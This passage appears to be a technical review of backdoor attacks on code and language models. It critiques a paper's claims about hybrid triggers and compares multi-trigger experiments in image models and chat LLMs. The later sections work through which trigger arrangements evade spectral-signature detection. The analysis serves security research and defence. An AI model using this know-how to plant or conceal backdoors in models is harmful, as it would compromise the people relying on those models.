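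| Setting | Independence baseline (%) | Observed hybrid (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, 1% | 93.1 | 89.5 | −3.6 |
| Java, 5% | 98.9 | 98.7 | −0.2 |
| Java, 10% | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| Python, 1% | 91.0 | 86.3 | −4.7 |
| Python, 5% | 97.9 | 97.2 | −0.7 |
| Python, 10% | 99.6 | 99.5 | −0.1 |

The hybrid is below the baseline in five of the six settings. The exception is Java at 10%, where the hybrid's reported 99.9% is 0.04 points above the unrounded baseline of 99.86%, which is less than the rounding error in the reported figure. The four settings at 5% and 10% are not very informative because their baselines are already about 98% or more. Only the two settings at 1% leave much room for synergy, and there the hybrid fell short by 3.6 and 4.7 points.

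The calculation assumes that each component works as well inside the hybrid as it does in a model trained on it alone, which may overestimate the hybrid's attack success. Image and language models often rely mostly on one component of a stacked trigger, and if the model here did the same, its success rate would be closer to that of dead code alone. The calculation also assumes that either component is enough to activate the backdoor, which is not true of a backdoor that requires all of its components.

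The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the two components fail independently. Some functions may resist any trigger, perhaps because they are unusually long or because their ordinary summary is so predictable that it is hard to displace with the marker phrase. The components would then fail on the same functions more often than chance implies. Without independence, a pair that succeeds whenever either component would succeed alone could have an ASR anywhere between 78.6% and 100% in Java at 1%. It would be 78.6% if the signature works only where dead code also works, and 100% if the two never fail together.

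The observed 89.5% is almost exactly in the middle of this range. The pair would reach it if the signature failed on 49% of the functions where dead code fails, compared with 32% of functions overall. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19 between the two kinds of failure, and matching the Python result would take one of about 0.23. Neither correlation is large, so one trigger working where the other fails can explain the whole gain, without the stronger association with the target that Geng proposes as one source of synergy.

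Overlapping failures could also hide some synergy. If the components tend to fail on the same functions, simple backup would give an ASR below 93.1%, and a hybrid could exceed that lower figure without reaching the 93.1% independence baseline. The results therefore provide no evidence of synergy but cannot exclude a modest amount. A researcher could narrow this down by running the dead-code model and the signature model on the same test functions and measuring the share on which both fail. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the ASR to expect from backup alone, without assuming independence.

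### The formula for attack success

Geng also gives what the paper calls a theoretical guarantee, that a hybrid trigger's expected ASR satisfies

E[ASR] ≥ 1 − exp(−αpN).

Here p is the poisoning rate and N is the number of training samples, so pN is the number of poisoned samples. The constant α measures how efficiently the model learns the link between trigger and target. Geng says it depends on the model and on how distinctive the trigger is, with typical values from 0.1 to 0.5 for CodeBERT-type models. The formula has the form we would expect if each poisoned sample had a small, independent chance of teaching the model the link, and one success was enough.

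The stated values of α do not fit the experiment. With 1,649 poisoned functions and α at its minimum of 0.1, the exponent is −164.9 and the guaranteed ASR is almost exactly 100%. The same minimum would apply to any trigger with an α in the stated range, including dead code and the signature. All three measured ASRs, at 78.6%, 67.8% and 89.5%, are well below it. Even with α at 0.1, the formula would guarantee an ASR of about 90% from only 23 poisoned functions.

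Geng suggests estimating α from an observed ASR by solving the formula for it:

α = −ln(1 − ASR) / (pN).

For the Java hybrid, this gives about 0.0014 at a 1% poisoning rate, 0.0005 at 5% and 0.0004 at 10%. The Python values are about 0.0008, 0.0003 and 0.0002. The largest of these is about 70 times smaller than the bottom of the stated range. More importantly, α is not constant. It falls by roughly 70% as the poisoning rate rises from 1% to 10%, so an estimate at one rate is of little use at another. Using the Java estimate from 1%, the formula implies that the hybrid would fail on about one in 78,000 triggered functions at 5%, but in the experiment it failed on 13 in every 1,000.

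The formula also depends only on the number of poisoned samples, since it uses p and N as a product. Wang and colleagues kept that number at 20 and changed the amount of clean data. With 300,000 training functions, a fixed dead-code trigger had an ASR of 82.9% on CodeT5 and 61.1% on CodeT5+. With the full 454,451 functions, the ASR fell to 2.16% and 2.94%. A value of α estimated from the smaller dataset would be badly wrong for the larger one.

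The formula doesn't imply synergy either. It has the same form for every trigger, so a hybrid can outperform its components only if its α is larger, and only an experiment can determine α. If two triggers act independently, their failure rates multiply, which is the same as adding their values of α. For Java at 1%, α is 0.00094 for dead code and 0.00069 for the signature, which add up to about 0.0016. The hybrid's α is 0.0014, again slightly less than two independent triggers would give.

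The rest of the theory concerns distances between programs. Geng argues that if each component multiplies the distance between two programs by at most a certain factor, the pair multiplies it by at most the product of the two factors. This limits how different the trigger can make two similar programs, but it doesn't help determine whether two components activate a backdoor more often than one. Another inequality limits clean accuracy and ASR together, but it contains an unspecified constant, so the results cannot test it.

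### Length and rarity as rival explanations

The hybrid trigger adds more code than either component. Over 1,000 test functions, Geng measured an average increase in code size of 5.2% for the signature, 7.8% for dead code and 10.4% for the hybrid, which makes the hybrid a third larger than dead code alone. The hybrid figure is a little odd, because Geng's formula for storage overhead implies that the two additions should total 13.0%.

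Wang and colleagues raised ASR considerably just by adding words to a dead-code trigger. They chose words that were about equally common in the training data, so differences in rarity do not explain the result.

It is unclear how far this applies to Geng's experiment. Wang and colleagues used five or ten poisoned functions, where Geng used at least 1,649, and they found no significant difference between triggers of similar length. The hybrid's extra length might explain much of its gain or very little. Geng's experiment lacked a control that padded a dead-code trigger to the same size as the hybrid. If the padded trigger also reached about 89% in Java at 1%, the second trigger family would have contributed no more than extra dead code could.

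Rarity is a related problem. In another test, Wang and colleagues varied one word in an otherwise fixed trigger and trained each model on 96 versions of the dataset, one for each word. Rarer words tended to give a higher ASR on all three models, with correlations between frequency and ASR of −0.22 for CodeT5, −0.11 for CodeT5+ and −0.40 for PLBART. The correlations for CodeT5 and PLBART were statistically significant. They also tried six symbols that never occur in the training data, such as Greek letters, and 17 of the 18 resulting models had an above-average ASR. Ye and colleagues, working with rewritten code patterns, likewise found that a pattern's rarity in public code and how quickly a model learns it both help to predict attack success.

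A hybrid could have an advantage because a combination of triggers is rarer than its parts. Many ordinary Java functions have a true-or-false parameter and an ordinary summary, and each one weakens the link between that kind of parameter and the marker phrase. Hardly any clean function has both such a parameter and the trigger's dead code, so the pair is a more reliable sign of the target than the parameter alone. However, the attacker might get the same benefit from a single trigger that is rarer to begin with. Rarity may also explain why the signature did worse than dead code in all six settings.

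### Weak single triggers

The hybrid's lead also depends on single triggers leaving room for improvement, which they often do not in comparable experiments. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* reports that, for the same model, dataset and task, fixed, grammar-generated and adaptive triggers all reached an ASR of 100% at a 1% poisoning rate, so a second component could not have raised it. Wang and colleagues found an ASR above 95% for every combination of trigger and model once the poisoning rate exceeded 0.5%.

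Geng's dead-code trigger appeared in 1,649 Java functions, and the model went through each of them ten times, yet the trigger failed on more than a fifth of the test functions. One possible reason is the batch size of 32, at which ASR fell sharply in Wang and colleagues' tests, though with far fewer poisoned functions. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* may have used other training settings, and the ambiguity about the target could also matter. None of these explanations is established, but an 11-point gain over an unusually weak trigger is a poor estimate of what an attacker would gain over a strong one.

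The size of any such gap also depends on the poisoning rate. In nearly all the tests by Wang and colleagues, ASR went from zero to above 80% as the poisoning rate rose from 0.03% to 0.09%, which is six more poisoned functions in a training set of 10,000. In that range, a trigger that is only slightly easier to learn can have a much higher ASR. At slightly higher rates, both triggers have an ASR close to 100% and the gap disappears.

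More training does not always raise a backdoor's ASR. With five poisoned functions, the ASR of a fixed trigger on CodeT5+ fell from over 90% after four passes through the data to about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues think the model had begun to memorise the poisoned functions whole and no longer recognised the trigger elsewhere. Which of two triggers has the higher ASR could therefore depend on when training stopped. Geng reports results for one training schedule and three widely spaced poisoning rates, so we don't know how ASR changes between those rates.

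Combining trigger types does not reliably help elsewhere either. In *AKRASIA*, Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) compared trigger types on six reasoning models. A comment alone was the most effective trigger in six of twelve settings, and a comment combined with dead code was the most effective in three.

### Missing tests and repeated runs

The experiment does not test the backup explanation, because Geng never ran the hybrid-trained model on functions that contain just one component. Geng also does not report how often the marker phrase appears in summaries of clean functions. That rate is probably close to zero for most of the triggers, but it could be higher for a signature trigger that resembles ordinary code. If clean functions with a true-or-false parameter sometimes set off the signature backdoor but not the hybrid, the hybrid would have a clear advantage that is not shown in the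 ASR table. The hybrid could instead be at a disadvantage if it is an any-one backdoor.

The experiment used one fixed seed, 42, for all its random choices, and its results include no measure of variation between runs. Such variation can be large. Lee and colleagues, who also attacked CodeBERT, repeated each test of randomly chosen poisoned samples five times. In their code-repair task, the average ASR was below 90% in nine of the fifteen settings, and the standard deviation in those nine ranged from 5.9 to 35.7 percentage points. An unpoisoned model almost never produces their target patch, so nearly all of this variation comes from how well the model learned the backdoor.

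Lee and colleagues used only about 90 to 140 poisoned samples in that task, and results may be steadier with thousands. But their largest swings came when a backdoor was only partly learned, and Geng's components at 1% also look partly learned, with ASRs between 64% and 79%. If single runs had a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, so a gap of 11 points would not be unusual by itself.

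The consistent ranking is better evidence. The hybrid came first in all six settings, which would happen by luck about once in 729 times if the three triggers were equally good and the settings independent. The settings are not fully independent, since they share a seed and a design, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The hybrid probably beats its components under this setup. The margin and the shortfall of 4 or 5 points from the independence baseline are much less certain. Repeating the 1% settings with several seeds would be an easy way to improve the estimate, and Geng says the evaluation code is public.

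### Figures that do not match the results

In the conclusion, Geng gives an average hybrid ASR of 92.3% "across tested models" and an improvement of 27.4% over the best single trigger. The experiment tested only one model, and neither figure follows from the results. The six hybrid ASRs average 95.2% and the six dead-code ASRs average 88.1%, a difference of 7.1 points, or 8.1% in relative terms. Even in Python at 1%, where the hybrid's lead over dead code was largest, the relative gain was 14.8%.

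Geng also makes smaller errors. The text puts the hybrid's gain over dead code in Python at 10.6 points, but the figure in the table is 11.1. It puts the average gap between Java and Python for hybrid triggers at 2.8 points, but the figure in the table is 1.7, and 2.8 appears to be the average for all three trigger types. Geng claims in the introduction that hybrids have a consistent advantage of 10 to 20 points over single triggers, but at poisoning rates of 5% and 10% the lead over dead code was between 2.1 and 8.3 points. These errors don't change the ranking of the triggers. But the 27.4% figure is more than three times the average relative gain in the paper's own table, so the results for individual settings are better to cite.

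## Attack success with several triggers in image and language models

Geng's hybrid trigger beat both of its components but fell short of what two independent triggers would achieve. In larger experiments on image and language models, many triggers can work in one model at once, but combining them seldom raises attack success above that of a good single trigger. In much of this work, the single triggers already succeed almost every time, so the experiments had little chance of showing a gain.

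### Ten image triggers in one model

Li, He and colleagues ran the widest set of attacks with several triggers. They took ten image triggers from earlier papers, including a single altered pixel (OnePixel), a checkerboard patch (BadNets), a blended pattern (Blend), a sinusoidal pattern (SIG), a photo filter (Nash) and a slight warp (WaNet). Two others, Trojan and Dynamic, use optimised patterns, and Dynamic makes a different one for each image. The researchers planted the triggers in two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, mostly using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes.

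On ResNet-18, one of the convolutional networks tested, models with a single trigger had an average attack success rate of 97.96%. A model with all ten triggers, planted by parallel poisoning, averaged 97.95%. Because the triggers were tested one at a time, the second figure shows that they can coexist in one model, but not what happens when two appear in the same image.

The overall poisoning rate was 10% in both cases, so a lone trigger had 5,000 poisoned images and each of the ten had only 500. Ten triggers could therefore share a large supply of poisoned images with almost no loss of attack success. Testing whether they helped or hindered each other would require single-trigger models with 500 images each. SIG's success rate rose from 92.34% alone to 99.56% alongside the other nine, with a tenth of the images. The other triggers may have helped it, since all ten had the same target, or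 the single-trigger run may have been unlucky. Li, He and colleagues give one figure per trigger and no measure of variation between runs.

Coexistence became much harder as each trigger's share shrank. The table gives the average ASR over the ten triggers and all four networks.

| Total poisoning rate | Images per trigger | Shared target (ASR, %) | Next-class target (ASR, %) | Random targets (ASR, %) |
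|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.5 | 88.0 | 86.4 |
| 1% | 50 | 82.9 | 38.4 | 65.7 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 64.0 | 15.4 | 41.2 |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.3 | 3.0 | 23.3 |

With a shared target, the average fell from 98.5% to 33.3%, but the decline varied widely between triggers. Dynamic still succeeded on 90.3% of images after the networks had trained on only ten examples of it, while Nash, WaNet and a trigger called Smooth succeeded on less than 6%. Li, He and colleagues attribute the failures at low rates to differences in trigger strength rather than interference. This is plausible, but they trained no single-trigger models at those rates to confirm it.

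The same table gives a rough idea of how much attack success falls when an attacker who can poison only 500 images splits them among ten triggers. Ten triggers averaged 98.5% when each had its own 500 images, and 82.9% when they shared 500. If a single trigger with 500 images would do about as well without the other nine in the model, splitting the images lowers attack success by about 16 points on average, and by far more for weak triggers such as Nash, which fell from 98.1% to 46.1%. In exchange, the attacker gets ten working triggers, which could help if a defence removes some of them.

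Attack success also depends on the choice of target. The next-class target is the class after the image's true one, so the model has to recognise the image as well as the trigger. With random targets, different triggers can lead to different classes. At the 10% rate, two of the ten triggers were much less successful with random targets than with a shared target. BadNets fell from 100% to 51.6%, and Adv from 99.8% to 41.8%.

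Adv is an altered version of the BadNets checkerboard. The two lower rates add up to 93%, and the sum was between 91% and 96% on each of the four networks. This is roughly what would happen if the model could hardly distinguish the two patterns and could output only one of their targets. Resemblance between triggers seems to lower attack success only when the triggers have different targets.

Some triggers failed even with plenty of poisoned data. One test used five triggers with a shared target on a 20-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger images, at a total poisoning rate of 10%. Trojan's attack success was only 18.6% on one network and 43.9% on the other, while Blend reached 92.4% and 99.7%. Li, He and colleagues give no result for Trojan alone on this dataset, so it may be weak on larger images, or the other triggers may have weakened its effect.

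Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering*, found the same coexistence in six image models. Before they applied their defence, ASR was near 100% with one to nine triggers, at poisoning rates from 1% to 10%. They appear to set the rate for each trigger separately. If so, their 1% matches the 10% row in the table above, where each of ten triggers has 1%, rather than the 1% row, where ASR was 82.9%.

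### The ceiling effect

When one trigger already succeeds on 98% of inputs, adding a second can raise the success rate by at most two percentage points, so a useless second trigger would give nearly the same result as a very helpful one. This ceiling effect limits what most of these experiments can show about combining triggers.

The stacked image triggers of Vu and colleagues did no better than COMBAT, a strong single trigger that a neural network generates. Their attack success rates were within 0.1 percentage points of each other on all three datasets, and both were close to 100%. These results give no reason to combine triggers if the only goal is a higher attack success rate.

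High poisoning rates also hide differences between triggers. In the shared-target tests by Li, He and colleagues, all ten triggers were within 6 points of one another at a total rate of 10%, but the gap between the strongest and the weakest was 88 points at 0.2%.

Low poisoning rates are therefore the more informative test. At 0.2%, Blend succeeded on 52.4% of images and SIG on 50.0%. If they failed independently, the pair would succeed on about 76%, so synergy could add up to 24 points. A researcher could measure each trigger in its own model, then stack both in the same ten training images and compare the result with 76%. Dynamic would be a poor choice for this experiment because it already succeeds on 90.3% of images at this poisoning rate, which leaves little room for improvement.

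Very weak triggers can also help test for synergy. At the lowest poisoning rate, Smooth and Nash each succeeded on about 2% of images. Independence predicts about 4% for the pair, so a hybrid that reached 40% would be strong evidence of synergy. But with only ten poisoned images, any such comparison would need many training runs. Low poisoning rates also matter most in practice, because an attacker who contributes to a large public dataset is more likely to control a tiny share of it than a tenth.

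### Four triggers in one image

Li, He and colleagues also built a hybrid by stacking BadNets, Dynamic, Nash and WaNet in the same CIFAR-10 images. It succeeded on at least 90% of triggered images, while in their single-trigger tests BadNets reached 100% and Dynamic 99.97%. These results give no sign that combining the triggers raised ASR, although the comparison is not quite fair to the hybrid, because blending the four patterns in turn left each one weaker than it would be alone.

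At the end of training, Nash alone activated the hybrid's backdoor on 52.86% of images and WaNet alone on 21.37%. The model had therefore learned neither to respond reliably to any one component nor to require all of them.

These rates were much higher earlier in training. Within the first 20 passes through the data, Nash alone reached 96.70% and WaNet 45.81%. Halfway through training, even Blend and SIG could activate the backdoor, although neither was part of the hybrid, but by the end they no longer could. The model seems to have first learned a loose rule, something like "this image has been altered", and then narrowed it. How well a hybrid tolerates a missing component may therefore depend on when training stops. Stopping early would make the backdoor more tolerant of damage to the trigger, but also more likely to activate on images with unrelated alterations.

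Dynamic's contribution is less clear. Li, He and colleagues write in one passage that it does not work well as part of a hybrid, but in another they report that it keeps a high ASR whatever the order of stacking, while triggers applied early can lose their effect.

### Overwriting and cross-activation

Li, He and colleagues studied overwriting, in which a later trigger weakens an earlier one, by training ResNet-18 on a sequence of triggers, with ten passes through the data for each. OnePixel's ASR was 91.85% after its own stage, but fell to 40.95% after the BadNets stage and 2.48% after the Trojan stage.

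The cause is unclear. In Li, He and colleagues' formula for sequential poisoning, the earlier poisoned images stay in the dataset when the next trigger is added. If the experiment followed the formula, the model lost the OnePixel backdoor while still training on OnePixel images, which is odd because that trigger coexisted with nine others in parallel poisoning. If each stage used only the newest trigger's images, ordinary forgetting would explain the drop, and the drop would not show that the triggers conflict.

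Cross-activation occurs when one trigger sets off a backdoor that the model learned from another. After the Trojan stage of training, Dynamic patterns produced the target on 79.18% of images, although the model had not yet encountered them. After the later Dynamic stage, the Trojan pattern produced it on 93.66%. Li, He and colleagues count both results as cross-activation, but the second is weaker evidence because the model might have kept its Trojan backdoor.

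They suggest three causes for these interactions, which they call preliminary and have not tested. Visible, easily learned triggers may dominate training and displace fainter ones. Different triggers may share internal features, so that one activates neurons trained for another. Traces of an old trigger may also persist in the weights and become active again when a similar pattern appears. For example, the attack success of BadNets had dropped to 45% but recovered to 100% after the Dynamic stage.

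Some separate evidence supports the idea of shared features. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats a backdoor as a region of a model's feature space that many inputs can reach. In its experiments, patterns optimised to move inputs towards that region succeeded more than 90% of the time, even after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. This may help explain why an unfamiliar trigger can sometimes activate a backdoor.

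### One phrase, alternatives and stacked phrases

Language models offer a more direct comparison because Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, fine-tuned chat models on triggers both separately and together. The three triggers were an invented word, a short phrase about a topic, and a phrase giving the current year. They trained some models on each trigger alone, some on poisoned instructions that each contained one of the three, chosen at random, and some on poisoned instructions that each contained all three at separate places.

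The clearest differences appeared in sentiment steering, where the backdoor makes the model write with a particular attitude.

| Model | Invented word (ASR, %) | Topic phrase (ASR, %) | Year phrase (ASR, %) | One of the three (ASR, %) | All three (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 65.0 | 13.8 | 5.1 | 18.6 | 63.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 74.5 | 81.7 | 13.2 | 28.1 | 88.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 85.3 | 39.0 | 13.1 | 15.3 | 91.3 |
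| Mistral-7B | 92.3 | 72.7 | 9.3 | 12.1 | 80.2 |

Alternative triggers scored only 12% to 28%, and the weak year phrase is only part of the reason. If the test inputs had used the three triggers equally often and each had worked as well as it did alone, the four models would have scored about 28%, 56%, 46% and 58%, all higher than their actual scores. Each alternative had only about a third of the poisoned examples, which is probably too few for a behaviour as varied as writing with a given attitude.

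Putting all three triggers in the same instruction avoids this problem, because every poisoned example then contains all of them. The stacked version beat its best component by 7 points on LLaMA-2-13B and by 6 points on LLaMA-3-8B. It did worse than the invented word alone on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

There is no sign of synergy on any of the four models. If the three triggers had failed independently and any one had been enough for the attack to succeed, the success rates would have been about 71%, 96%, 92% and 98%. The stacked trigger fell short of these figures on every model, by about 1 point on LLaMA-3-8B and 18 points on Mistral-7B. As with Geng's results, overlapping failures could account for some of the shortfall.

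Small gaps in the table deserve little weight. Li, Huang and colleagues set aside 200 test instructions for this task, but 200 tests cannot produce the stacked trigger's unrounded score of 63.33% on LLaMA-2-7B. That score matches 38 successes out of 60, and the invented word's 65% matches 39 out of 60, so the two triggers may have differed by a single answer.

The other three tasks were misclassifying sentiment, refusing requests and complying with harmful ones. Across the sixteen combinations of task and model, the stacked trigger beat the invented word in four, tied in two and did worse in ten. Both ties were in misclassification, where the invented word had an ASR of 100% on every model, so no combined trigger could have beaten it. In the refusal task, the stacked trigger was worse on all four models, by 2 to 12 points.

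Alternative triggers did much better in the refusal task, with attack success of 90% to 96%. The refusal is a fixed response, and a third of the poisoned examples was apparently enough to teach it. Splitting poisoned examples between triggers therefore reduces attack success more when the target behaviour is harder to learn.

These experiments are only a partial guide to hybrids. All three triggers are fixed pieces of text, so they belong to a single trigger family. Li, Huang and colleagues describe the stacked version as a composite backdoor, which should activate only when every component is present. They report no tests with a component missing, so the models may have responded mainly to the invented word. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much less capable than current ones.

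### Similar triggers reinforce each other

The best evidence that triggers can strengthen one another comes from Sivapiromrat and colleagues, who planted several two-word names as triggers in models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They used parallel poisoning, with 150 poisoned examples (3% of the training set) for each name, so the total amount of poisoned data grew with the number of triggers.

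They first planted three names chosen without regard to similarity, both separately and together. In all nine combinations of name and model, planting the names together changed the ASR by less than 1.5 points, raising it in six cases and lowering it in three. As with the image triggers, combining the names brought no clear gain or loss.

Next they chose names by their distance from "James Bond" in the model's embedding space, where words the model treats alike have similar lists of numbers. They found the 100 nearest neighbours of "James" and of "Bond", combined them into new names such as "Jim Bar", and sorted these into near, middle and distant groups. They then trained models on "James Bond" plus names from one group. The table shows the results for LLaMA 3.2-3B, which chose the target label about 20% of the time even without a trigger.

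| Test input | "James Bond" only (ASR, %) | Plus near names (ASR, %) | Plus middle names (ASR, %) | Plus distant names (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 86.8 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 88.2 |
| "James" alone | 42.7 | 70.9 | 52.1 | 43.0 |
| "Bond" alone | 40.8 | 51.8 | 46.4 | 44.8 |
| One word in between | 74.3 | 89.1 | 82.2 | 70.3 |
| Twenty words in between | 43.7 | 86.4 | 65.3 | 45.7 |

For the full name, the extra triggers raised the ASR by less than 2 points, and by about the same amount in all three groups, so similarity cannot explain the rise. It could be due to chance, since a LLaMA model trained only on "James Bond" scored 89.5% in the earlier coexistence test, higher than any figure in the first row. Similar triggers significantly increased attack success only when the trigger was damaged or incomplete, although Sivapiromrat and colleagues state the claim without that limit.

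Adding near names raised the attack success rate of "James" alone by 28 points, and the backdoor still worked on 86.4% of inputs when twenty words separated the two halves of the name. The other two models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Gemma 2-2B, behaved similarly when given "James" alone.

Adding distant names also increased the number of poisoned examples, but it barely changed the results for partial or separated triggers. The reinforcement with near names must therefore come from their similarity. Sivapiromrat and colleagues think the model forms one shared representation for a cluster of similar triggers instead of learning each name separately.

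The results of this kind of reinforcement can equally be described as a sharp rise in false activations, a drawback they don't discuss. Once the model had trained on near names, the word "John" alone, which is part of one of those names, produced the target on 69.9% of inputs. "John" is far more common in ordinary text than the full trigger, so the backdoor would fire by accident much more often.

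### What this implies for unlike triggers

A signature change and a piece of dead code don't look much alike. If the pattern from these names holds for code, the pair should behave like the distant names, where each trigger works but neither strengthens the other. That would fit Geng's results, in which the hybrid's advantage was no larger than could come from one trigger working when the other failed.

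It also creates a tension between two of Geng's claims. The reinforcement that Sivapiromrat and colleagues found depends on triggers having similar representations, but Geng's stealth claim requires the components to leave traces in different directions within the model. Triggers similar enough to reinforce each other are therefore unlikely to provide that stealth.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Sivapiromrat and colleagues put each name in separate training examples, whereas Geng put both components in the same functions. A model can learn to link unlike components because they always occur together, which an experiment with parallel poisoning cannot detect. Second, distance between word embeddings may be a poor guide to how a code model represents a whole statement or a function's signature.

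Backdoors can be connected through their outputs as well as their triggers. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors with different behaviours in language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured the effect on the others. In Llama 3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Removing a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence left the French one almost intact. Further training on clean text did not suppress any of the backdoors.

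Bouger and colleagues compared the internal changes caused by each removal. The closer these were to the changes needed to remove another backdoor, the lower that backdoor's remaining ASR, with average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.95 on the four Llama and Qwen models. All eight triggers were sequences of three uncommon words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that format. But even with the same format, the French backdoor's remaining ASR varied with which of the others they removed. The components of a hybrid share a target, so they could be connected in this way even if they look very different.

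Neither this study nor the one by Chatterjee and colleagues repeats the comparison between near and distant triggers. A direct test for hybrids would combine pairs of similar triggers in some models and pairs of dissimilar triggers in others, match the pairs for strength, and use a poisoning rate low enough that each trigger alone succeeds about half the time.

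## How combined triggers appear to a spectral detector

Geng also claims that a hybrid trigger is stealthier because it spreads the attack's trace over several dimensions. Simple arithmetic suggests the opposite when the components share a sample. In Geng's tests, the detector missed most of the hybrid samples, but even more of the samples with only the signature trigger.

### How spectral detection works

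Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced the method for image classifiers. It cleans a suspect training set, and the defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like. The steps are:

1. Train a model on the suspect data. Run each training sample through it and record the sample's representation R(x) from one of the model's later layers.
2. Within each class, compute the average representation R̄ and subtract it from every sample's representation, which centres them on zero.
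3. Put the centred representations into a matrix, one row per sample, and find its leading right singular vector v. This is the direction along which the samples vary most.
4. Score each sample by its squared projection onto that direction, s(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the largest number of samples that the defender thinks could be poisoned.
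6. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining data.

A spectral detector relies on poisoned samples sharing a feature that clean samples lack. For a model to classify a plane with a trigger as a bird, the trigger's signal must outweigh the features that make the image look like a plane. As *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains, the representations of poisoned samples then align more with one another than with the clean samples in their class, which creates a dominant outlying direction. In one example from Tran and colleagues, adding backdoored cars to the "cat" class raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second largest only from 892 to 1,031.

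The triggers were single pixels and small shapes on CIFAR-10 images. With 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000, one round of cleaning left at most seven of them. With 250 added, it left as many as 57, in the attack with the weakest backdoor. The same calculation failed on the raw images because the trigger's signal was too weak before the model amplified it.

The poisoning rate in these experiments is a share of one class. The 250 images were 5% of the target class but about 0.5% of the whole dataset. A model that writes summaries has no classes, so the detector has to examine all the functions together. A poisoning rate of 1% then means 1% of the samples it examines, which makes the trace fainter.

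Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that the original method did not work well on code, so they scored functions along several leading directions instead of one. Neither token counts nor the model's token embeddings separated poisoned functions from clean ones. In a recurrent network, the output of the encoder, which reads the code, separated them clearly. For a model that reads code as a syntax tree, detection required context vectors, which are the weighted mixtures of encoded input that the model uses to choose each output word. Each function has several context vectors and receives the highest score among them.

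### A toy model of stacking and splitting

A toy model with invented numbers shows what combining triggers might do to the trace. Suppose a share ε of the samples carries a trigger that shifts their representations by a fixed vector Δ, and that these samples otherwise vary just as clean ones do. By the covariance calculation in Tran and colleagues, the trigger adds a variance of

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

along the direction of Δ. Clean data also vary more in some directions than in others. In the toy model, clean variance is the same in every direction except one, where it is higher by 1.5. That direction is perpendicular to the triggers' shifts. A detector that uses only the leading direction will therefore find the trigger if it adds more than 1.5, and will follow harmless variation if it adds less.

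In this example, two triggers shift representations in perpendicular directions, each shift has a squared length of 40, and the poisoning rate is 5%.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Added variance | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger in every poisoned sample | 0.05 × 0.95 × 40 | 1.9 | Trigger |
| Both triggers in every poisoned sample | 0.05 × 0.95 × 80 | 3.8 | Trigger |
| Each trigger in a separate half | 0.025 × 0.975 × 40 | About 1.0 in each of two directions | Clean data |

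Stacking the two triggers doubles the added variance, because their shifts are perpendicular and the squared lengths add up to 80. Every poisoned sample moves by the same combined shift, so the two triggers leave a trace along a single direction, the diagonal between their shifts. The leading singular vector can lie along that diagonal.

Only the split arrangement hides the triggers, because each trigger shifts half as many samples and the two groups move in different directions. But the two trigger directions still rank second and third, so a defender who scores samples along the top three directions would find both.

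With these numbers, stacked triggers become the leading direction at a poisoning rate of about 1.9%, a single trigger at 3.9% and split triggers at 7.5%. A theorem by Tran and colleagues also suggests that stacking makes triggers easier to detect. If neither the clean nor the poisoned group has a variance above σ² in any direction, detection works whenever the squared distance between the groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoning rate. Stacking two equal, perpendicular triggers doubles the squared distance, so the guarantee applies at half the poisoning rate required for a single trigger.

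The result changes if the two shifts are not perpendicular. At an angle θ, the squared length of the combined shift is

80(1 + cos θ).

Shifts in the same direction give 160, which makes the hybrid even more visible. Shifts 120 degrees apart give 40, the same as one trigger. The pair is harder to detect than either component only at wider angles, where the shifts largely cancel. Training does little to encourage this cancellation, since both triggers predict the same output and cancelling the shifts would tend to weaken the backdoor too. It could still happen if part of each shift comes from how a pretrained model represents unusual code in general.

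The two triggers could also merge into one feature, which seems more likely because the shift only has to be large enough to produce the attacker's output. If a squared length of 40 is enough, training may produce 40 for the pair, and the hybrid would then be as visible as a single trigger. If a model responds to only one component, as several image and language models did, the hybrid would leave much the same trace as that component alone.

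A researcher could distinguish these cases by running four versions of each test function (with neither component, with each one alone, and with both) through the model trained on the hybrid. The average shifts would show whether the components add, cancel or merge. Geng reports how many poisoned samples the detector found, but not these shifts.

### Geng's detection results

Geng tested the detector on the Java models, with encoder outputs and with context vectors. The table gives detection recall and the ASR of a model retrained on the cleaned data.

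| Trigger and poisoning rate | Encoder: recall (%) | Encoder: ASR after cleaning (%) | Context: recall (%) | Context: ASR after cleaning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code, 1% | 92.4 | 12.3 | 87.6 | 18.5 |
| Dead code, 5% | 95.8 | 8.7 | 93.2 | 10.2 |
| Dead code, 10% | 98.3 | 3.5 | 96.7 | 5.8 |
| Signature, 1% | 18.6 | 62.4 | 15.3 | 65.8 |
| Signature, 5% | 25.2 | 78.5 | 22.7 | 80.3 |
| Signature, 10% | 31.5 | 86.9 | 28.4 | 88.7 |
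| Hybrid, 1% | 24.3 | 82.7 | 21.8 | 85.4 |
| Hybrid, 5% | 32.6 | 91.5 | 29.4 | 93.8 |
| Hybrid, 10% | 38.2 | 96.2 | 35.7 | 97.5 |

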